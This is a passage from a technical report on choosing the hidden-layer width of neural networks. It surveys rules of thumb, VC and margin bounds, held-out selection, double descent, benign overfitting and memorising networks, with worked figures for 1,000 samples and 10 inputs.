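and is then of order √(d log n / n). The excess classification error is at most twice the square root of this, which gives n^(−1/4) apart from d and the logarithm. With every constant set to 1, the best width for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs is about 4, but the real constants depend on how smooth the unknown function is. Sarle warns that such results are very sensitive to their assumptions. If all we know is that the function has one bounded derivative, the approximation error may shrink as slowly as k^(−1/d). With 10 inputs, halving it could then take 1,024 times as many units.

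Fraiman and Fraiman (2026), in *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints*, apply the same conditions on k to the detection of rare cases. For example, a screening programme that can follow up only 50 patients a day with MRI scans needs the classifier that finds the most true cases while flagging at most 50 people a day. The two-layer networks that respect such a limit are a subset of all two-layer networks of the same width, so they cannot produce more dichotomies, and Baum and Haussler's count still applies. Fraiman and Fraiman conclude that, under the conditions on k, the network that finds the most training cases within the limit approaches the best possible classifier within it.

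Their theorem assumes that the fraction of the population each network would flag is known, but in practice one must estimate it from a separate calibration sample. Their experiments, on credit card defaults in Taiwan, used random forests, support vector machines and nearest neighbours but no neural networks, so they do not test the conditions on k.

Consistency is also possible outside these conditions. Ko and Huo proved it for ReLU networks that are at least n units wide and fit every training sample, as long as the number of nonzero weights is at most proportional to n and the weights are not too large.

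### Where the rules of thumb come from

The rule of 2d + 1 hidden units, or 21 for 10 inputs, goes back to a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1957. For any continuous function f of d inputs between 0 and 1, there are continuous functions of one variable such that

f(x) = g₁(s₁) + … + g₂d₊₁(s₂d₊₁), where each s is a sum φ₁(x₁) + … + φ_d(x_d)

with its own set of functions φ. Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with suggesting in 1987 that the theorem could be useful for neural networks. If each of the 2d + 1 terms is a hidden unit, the formula looks like a two-layer network.

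Kolmogorov's terms, however, differ from ordinary hidden units. They apply curved functions to each input before summing the results, and the outer functions g change with f, whereas σ is fixed. Girosi and Poggio (1989) called the theorem "irrelevant" in the subtitle of *Representation Properties of Networks*. According to Schmidt-Hieber (2021), one reason is that the original proof does not construct the functions and so gives little insight into how the representation works. Kurková replied by approximating all the one-variable functions with weighted sums of sigmoids. This makes the theorem relevant to real networks, but each function then needs its own sigmoids, so 2d + 1 is no longer the number of units.

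For threshold units the rule is simply false. With 10 inputs, 21 units cannot fit alternating labels on 212 points of the moment curve.

Other rules base the number of hidden units on the number of inputs and outputs. One sets it at two thirds of the inputs and outputs combined, a rule Sarle traces to a commercial software company's FAQ. Two textbooks from the 1990s set the maximum at twice the number of inputs. With 10 inputs and one output, the first rule gives about 7 hidden units and the second allows up to 20.

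Sarle calls such rules "nonsense" because they ignore the number of samples, the noise in the labels and the complexity of the boundary. In the two-spirals problem, for example, 194 points in the plane lie on two interleaved spirals, one for each class. A single hidden layer needs about 50 smooth units to separate them, but the rules allow 2 and 4. The rules can also overestimate the number of units needed. A label that is 1 only when every input in some subset is 1 needs no hidden units, even with 100 inputs.

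Rules that compare weights with samples at least depend on n. A typical one, according to Sarle, requires 30 samples per weight. With 1,000 samples and 10 inputs, that allows only 2 hidden units, whereas two samples per weight would allow 41. Sarle considers such rules crude because two samples per weight may be more than enough for noise-free numerical targets, while 30 may be too few for very noisy classes.

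A derivation from VC bounds can also go wrong. Pinto and Gopalan (2019), in *Limiting Network Size within Finite Bounds for Optimization*, set the maximum width of a sigmoid network at the smaller of

16n/(d(d − 8)) − 1 and 2^(d/2 − 2) − 1

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, these two values are 799 and 7, so the maximum is 7. Its closeness to Widrow's 8 is a coincidence. The 7 comes from a condition under which Akito Sakurai's lower bound on the VC dimension holds, and that condition is no reason to avoid wider networks. With 7,200 samples and the same 10 inputs, the maximum is still 7, while Widrow's rule allows 59. With 1,000 samples and 20 inputs, the maximum rises to 65 even though each unit has more weights to learn, while Widrow's rule allows only 4.

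| Rule | Width for 1,000 samples, 10 inputs | Derivation for classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 samples per weight | 2 | none given |
| Two thirds of inputs plus outputs | 7 | none |
| Pinto and Gopalan's maximum | 7 | misuses a condition of a VC bound |
| Widrow, ten samples per weight | 8 | form from VC bounds, constant from experience |
| Twice the inputs | 20 | none |
| 2d + 1 | 21 | none for ordinary units |

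### Choosing the width on held-out data

Sarle's alternative is to train networks of several widths, estimate each network's error on samples not used for training, and choose the width with the lowest estimate. Suppose we train ten networks of different widths on 800 of the 1,000 samples and test them on the other 200. For a network with a true error of 10%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average is far from its expected value, all ten estimates are within about 12 percentage points of the true errors with at least 95% confidence.

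This guarantee also has to hold for several networks at once, but only for ten, and the 200 test samples were not used to choose their weights. The guarantee does not depend on k or d, so it applies equally to networks with 2 hidden units and with 10,000, whereas the VC bound for 1,000 samples gave nothing useful for more than 2 hidden units.

Holding out samples leaves fewer for training. Cross-validation rotates the held-out part through the data so that every sample is used for training, but each network must be trained many times. The selected network's error estimate is also too optimistic, because its low held-out error is partly luck. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of samples not used for training or selection.

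The range of widths worth trying depends on the training method. With conventional optimisation and no other safeguard against overfitting, Sarle saw little point in having more weights than samples, which sets the maximum at 83 units for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Sarle thought it prudent to stay below half as many weights as samples, which lowers the maximum to 41 units. For early stopping, which halts training when the error on held-out samples starts to rise, Sarle recommended using many hidden units to avoid poor local optima, but saw no advantage in having more hidden units than samples. That limit is 1,000 units in this example, 125 times as many as Widrow's rule allows.

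## When networks wider than the limit still generalise

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, Widrow's rule allows 8 hidden units, and the classical bounds give no useful guarantee for more than 2. Yet many networks with more parameters than samples predict well. The bounds still hold because they cover the worst network of a given width. Training produces only one network, and a property other than its width may give a better guarantee.

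### Small weights instead of few weights

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, proved that small weights can keep a network's error low even if their number has no limit. The proof uses the sizes of the outputs as well as their signs. Choose a margin γ between 0 and 1 before training, and find the fraction of training samples that the network either gets wrong or gets right with an output smaller than γ in size. An earlier conference paper, *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …*, gives the bound with its constants. With probability at least 1 − p, every network in the class has an error of at most that fraction plus ε, where

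ε² = (2/n) × [D ln(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/p)]

Here D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16, a version of the VC dimension that ignores small differences in output. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter at this scale, which means that each point can be given a fixed reference level such that, for every labelling, some network's output is at least γ/16 above the level at the points labelled 1 and at least γ/16 below it at the others.

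If the hidden outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most A, then f is A times a weighted average of hidden units, some with their signs reversed. If we draw N of these units at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute values of their output weights, and multiply their plain average by A, the result equals f on average, with a mean squared error of at most A²/N. For example, if A is 5, some choice of 100 units matches f on the samples to within a root-mean-square error of ½, however many units the original network has.

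To within an error of γ, a network of any width therefore behaves like one with about A²/γ² units, each with about d weights. This makes D at most of order A²d/γ², apart from logarithms, although the VC dimension of the class is infinite. If the inputs are bounded and the weights into each hidden unit also add up to at most A in size, the error exceeds the margin-based fraction by at most order

A³√(log d / n)

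again apart from logarithms. The width does not appear, and the number of inputs hardly matters, but doubling A takes 64 times as many samples to offset.

The margin condition suits networks that minimise squared error on labels of 1 and −1. If the mean squared error is 0.01, at most 4% of the training samples can have an output with the wrong sign or a magnitude below ½, because each such sample has a squared error of at least 0.25.

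The explicit constants are too large for the result to be useful with 1,000 samples, since ε is about 0.7 even when D = 1. When D = 10, reducing ε to 0.1 takes about a million samples. Bartlett offered the result as a plausible explanation of why large networks generalise, and as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep the weights small.

A network with non-negative output weights can fit the data well only if those weights are small. *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights* (2021) proves, under mild assumptions about the data, that the total output weight is bounded whenever the training error is small on enough samples. The number of samples required is polynomial in d, and the result holds for any width and training method. Intuitively, non-negative contributions cannot cancel, so large weights would produce large outputs. The ReLU version of Baum's slices relies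 on cancellation, since its enormous output weights come in pairs with opposite signs.

### The same network on true and random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used random-label experiments to show that a network's size predicts little about its error. They trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, cropped to 2,352 inputs each. One was a two-layer network with 512 hidden units, where Widrow's rule would have allowed two. It had 1,209,866 parameters, about 24 per image. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network again.

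| Training labels | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | 99.8% | 50.4% |
| True | no | 100% | 50.5% |
| Random | no | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The network trained on true labels was a mediocre image classifier, but its accuracy was five times the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

All three rows have the same n, d and k, but in the last row the test error exceeds the training error by 89 percentage points. A bound on this gap that depends only on n, d and k, and holds for every source of data, must be large enough to cover that case, so it is too loose to be useful for the true labels.

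The size of the weights could distinguish the two cases, since the total weight needed to fit random labels grows at least as fast as √n. But the explicit weight penalty made almost no difference to test accuracy, so if small weights explain the result, gradient descent must have kept them small without the penalty.

The architecture mattered much more than the number of parameters. A convolutional network with about 1.6 million parameters also fitted random labels perfectly, but when trained on true labels it reached 86% test accuracy without weight decay or altered copies of the images. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the fraction randomised.

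### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In the classical picture, test error falls as a network widens, then rises as the network starts to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) found that test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, the size at which trained networks first fit all the training labels, and then fell again as the networks grew.

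They trained two-layer networks with squared error on 4,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 784 inputs and ten outputs. The smallest network had about 3,000 parameters and the largest about 800,000, or roughly 1,000 hidden units. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. The training set has 40,000 target values, ten for each image, so the peak came where the network had about one parameter per target value.

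In another experiment, they froze a hidden layer of random cosine units and trained only the output weights on 10,000 images. This time test error peaked at 10,000 hidden units, and the widest layers had a lower test error than any layer below the threshold.

The position of the peak therefore depends on which weights are trained. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs and one output, the peak is near 1,000 units if the hidden layer is frozen. If all the weights are trained on squared error, W reaches n at about 83 units, and simulations by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi suggest a threshold near kd = n, or 100 units. If the network only has to get the signs right and the labels follow a simple rule, it may reach the threshold with far fewer units.

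The frozen layer also shows why there is a peak. Below the threshold, least squares has more equations than unknowns and averages out some of the noise in the labels. At the threshold there is only one solution, which must fit all the noise. The equations are nearly redundant there, so fitting the noise takes very large output weights. Above the threshold there are many solutions, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared output weights.

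Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2022) worked out the size of the effect in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. If the k hidden outputs behave like independent normal variables and the labels contain noise of variance s², the noise adds about s²k/(n − k) to the squared test error below the threshold and s²n/(k − n) above it. For 1,000 samples:

| Hidden units (k) | Error due to noise, as a multiple of s² |
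|---|---|
| 500 | 1 |
| 900 | 9 |
| 990 | 99 |
| 1,010 | 100 |
| 1,100 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |

The total error also depends on how well the hidden layer can represent the true rule, so a wider layer does not always predict better. The formula implies that extra samples can make predictions worse. With 1,000 frozen units, increasing the samples from 500 to 990 raises the noise term from s² to 99s².

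Label noise raises the peak and can also shift it to larger widths, because a network needs extra units to fit wrong labels. In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues saw both effects in deep networks. Without added label noise, some of their curves had a plateau instead of a peak.

Regularisation can remove the peak. In the same model, when the signal is as strong as the noise, the best possible penalty on the squared output weights keeps the total error at k = n to about 0.62s². Without the penalty, that error grows without limit.

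Early stopping works in a similar way, because gradient descent is slowest in the nearly redundant directions that require huge weights. In experiments by Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, stopping at the best moment removed most of the peak. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves a related result for a very wide network that follows a fixed linear model. Fitting a fixed share of the noise takes, on average, a training time at least proportional to n, so stopping much earlier leaves most of the noise unfitted.

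### Three outcomes of fitting noise

Double descent describes how error changes with width. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) instead considers how close the error of a network that fits every noisy label comes to the best possible error as n grows. It uses a classification that Neil Mallinar and colleagues proposed.

Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random, in both the training data and new data. No classifier can then have an error below 10% on new labels. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches 10%. It is tempered if the error settles at a higher value that is still well below the error from guessing, and catastrophic (also called harmful) if the network does little better than guessing.

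The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training sample, is a standard example of tempered overfitting. With many samples, the neighbour almost always has the same true label as the new point, so the prediction is wrong when exactly one of the two labels was flipped. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, this happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

Benign overfitting doesn't require a very wide network. A threshold network that follows the true rule will disagree with 100 of 1,000 training labels if those 100 are wrong. With 10 inputs and samples in general position, it needs at most 11 of Baum's slices, or 22 extra units, to fit those labels too. The slices can be as thin as we like, so they change the prediction at almost no new points. Such a network exists, but training may produce a different one.

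Harel and colleagues analysed two ways of choosing among the networks that fit. One takes the network with the fewest weights for a given depth, and the other draws a network at random from all those that fit. Their networks consist of threshold units, with binary inputs and weights of 0 or 1, and a smaller network of the same type generates the true labels. If each label is flipped independently with probability ε, the error of the smallest network tends to

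2ε(1 − ε)

which is again 18% for ε = 10%. The network disagrees with the true rule on about 10% of new inputs, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. If the flips can depend on the inputs, the proof gives only an upper limit, which is about 28% for the same noise level.

The proof that a small network can fit the noisy labels uses one part of the network to compute the true rule and another to memorise which labels were flipped. Two further layers combine their outputs with XOR. Specifying which 10% of n labels are wrong takes about 0.47n bits, and for large n the memorising part needs only about that many binary weights.

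The result for random networks covers layers about n^(3/4) units wider than those of the true network, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two adjacent layers of this width have about n^(3/2) connections between them, far more than the n samples. The total number of units must still be well below n. The proof requires at least 15 hidden layers, and 15 layers of this width have fewer than n units in total only when n exceeds about 50,000, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

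None of these results covers two-layer networks. They also require the number of samples to be much larger than d² log d but much smaller than 2^(d/2), so that the same input rarely appears twice with different labels. With d = 10 binary inputs, 2^(d/2) is 32, which rules out 1,000 samples.

Park and colleagues proved that a trained two-layer ReLU network can overfit benignly when the input dimension is fixed. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the labels are numbers between −1 and 1. Training minimises squared error in infinitely small steps while the output weights stay fixed. The result depends on an unusual choice of starting weights. A tiny fraction of the hidden units start with normally distributed weights, while each of the others is initially active only on a small cap of the sphere.

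The first group of units learns a smooth estimate of the true function. The units with small caps then fit the remaining error at each training sample, which adds a narrow spike there. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the caps have a radius of about 0.04, and the spikes change the predictions on new points by at most about 0.0003 in root mean square. The four-unit network at the start of the report also had narrow spikes around its training points, but it had no smooth estimate to predict the labels elsewhere.

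As the number of samples n grows, the training error goes to zero and the test error approaches the best possible. For labels of 1 and −1, the sign of f also becomes a nearly optimal classifier, because its excess classification error is at most the square root of the excess squared error. With 10 inputs, the proof requires a width of order n⁸, ignoring logarithms, which is 10²⁴ units for 1,000 samples. The training time grows like n³. In simulations of the infinitely wide version with 3 inputs, the excess error averaged 14% of the noise variance for 250 samples and 0.6% for 4,000.

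Researchers have proved that, for many standard models with a fixed input dimension, a perfect fit to noisy labels does not approach the best possible error. Park and colleagues leave open whether training can produce narrow spikes from more ordinary starting weights.

### The width of the target

If the true rule is a small network, its width can matter more than the width of the network trained on it. In *Local Linear Recovery Guarantee of Deep Neural Networks at Overparameterization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider a target network with k₀ tanh units (smooth sigmoids that run from −1 to 1) and no biases. The samples give the target's exact value, and the trained network has k ≥ k₀ units of the same kind.

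The wide network can represent the target by splitting the target's units into copies, because hidden units with the same input weights act as one unit whose output weight is the sum of theirs. When the network is linearised around such weights, as in the linear model described earlier, each unit contributes d + 1 features, one for its output weight and d for its input weights. Copies of a unit contribute the same features, so only k₀(d + 1) of the k(d + 1) features are independent. Within the linear model, almost any k₀(d + 1) samples are therefore enough to determine the target, and fewer are not.

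A target with 3 units and 10 inputs therefore takes 33 samples, whether the trained network has 3 hidden units or 3,000. This count is a best case because it comes from linearising the network around weights that already represent the target. It does not show that training from random weights reaches such weights.

In experiments, the number of samples that trained networks needed was fairly close to the best-case estimate. The target had 3 tanh units and 5 inputs, and the trained networks had 3 to 300 hidden units, with biases. The estimate was 21 samples at every width, although the widest network had 2,100 parameters. Networks with more than 3 units needed more than 21 samples to reach a test error near zero, but the number was much closer to 21 than to the parameter count. Training started from extremely small weights, and the learning rate was tuned for each setting.

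Extra connections increase the number of samples needed more than extra units do. For a target that applies one 3 × 3 filter across a 28 × 28 pixel image, the best-case estimate is 685 samples for a convolutional network, which reuses the filter's weights at every position, and up to 530,660 for a fully connected one.

*Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks* (Xia and Xu, 2025) proves that with at least two inputs, no finite set of points can distinguish all ReLU networks of a given width k ≥ 2. One reason is that a unit may be off at every point in the set, so the outputs there give no information about its weights. Such a finite set does exist for tanh and logistic units, and for any particular ReLU network there is a finite set that distinguishes it from all others of the same width. A ReLU network can still predict well without identifying the target exactly, provided that new samples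 rarely fall where the unidentified units affect the output.

Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, studied a trained network (the student) with the same width as its target network (the teacher). They used the replica method and assumed normally distributed inputs, fixed output weights, and many hidden units but a far larger input dimension. They predict a transition when the number of samples is proportional to the number of hidden weights. Below the transition, the student can fit the training data without any of its units resembling a particular teacher unit, and it generalises poorly. Above it, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit.

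For real labels without noise, the best possible method reaches zero error at about one sample per weight, close to the k₀(d + 1) estimate. But in simulations with 10 hidden units and 500 inputs (5,000 weights), gradient descent needed about 2.3 samples per weight (11,500 samples) to find the aligned solution with ReLU units, and about 2.5 (12,500 samples) with erf units.

Weight decay matters most below the transition, where strong decay keeps the student from memorising the samples and lowers its test error. The best decay strength jumps as the number of samples grows. In classification with noise-free labels and the best regularisation, the theory predicts that ReLU and erf units align without the abrupt transition that earlier work found for threshold units.

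### Perfect fits that predict badly

Baum's 100-unit network can fit all 1,000 samples and still predict badly, because its slices may be so thin that almost every new point gets the same label. Adding units with zero output weight can make the network arbitrarily wide without changing its predictions. The good results for wide networks therefore depend on which fit the training method produces.

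*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth. If the two classes are at least some distance c apart and the inputs have a bounded density, then for every training set, however large, some network fits it perfectly but classifies at most 51% of new samples correctly. This network has only about d + √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The construction adapts the deep networks of Vardi and colleagues so that they mislabel most points outside the training set.

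The VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can grow like the number of parameters times the number of layers. These networks have few parameters but about √n layers, so the product is about n, which is too large to give a useful bound on generalisation.

Yu and colleagues also state in their abstract that a memorising network must be at least as wide as the number of inputs d to generalise, but their theorem is narrower. It shows that for every width w, there is some d greater than w and some distribution for which every memorising network of width at most w is right on at most 51% of new samples. This does not rule out a network with 9 hidden units generalising on 10 inputs. Many distributions need far fewer units than inputs. For example, a single unit is enough for any d if one hyperplane separates the classes.

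For each distribution with separated classes, some fixed number of parameters, M, is enough to fit a training set of any size. Any method that always fits the data with at most M parameters generalises from about M² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. But no such method runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Using more parameters avoids this difficulty. Yu and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that encloses the training samples in convex regions, each containing samples of only one class, and builds a network that assigns that class to the whole region. The network has on the order of n²d parameters, or about 10 million for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, compared with 1,201 for Baum's slices.

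The number of samples this method needs depends on how many balls it takes to cover the distribution, where each ball's radius is just under a third of the distance from its centre to the other class. For d inputs between 0 and 1 and classes at distance c, the general upper limit on the number of balls is about (6.2d/c + 1)ᵈ. With 10 inputs and classes at distance 1, that is about 10¹⁸, although a favourable distribution may need far fewer. For some distributions, every memorising method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. On CIFAR-10, the method had lower test accuracy than networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which have no comparable guarantee.
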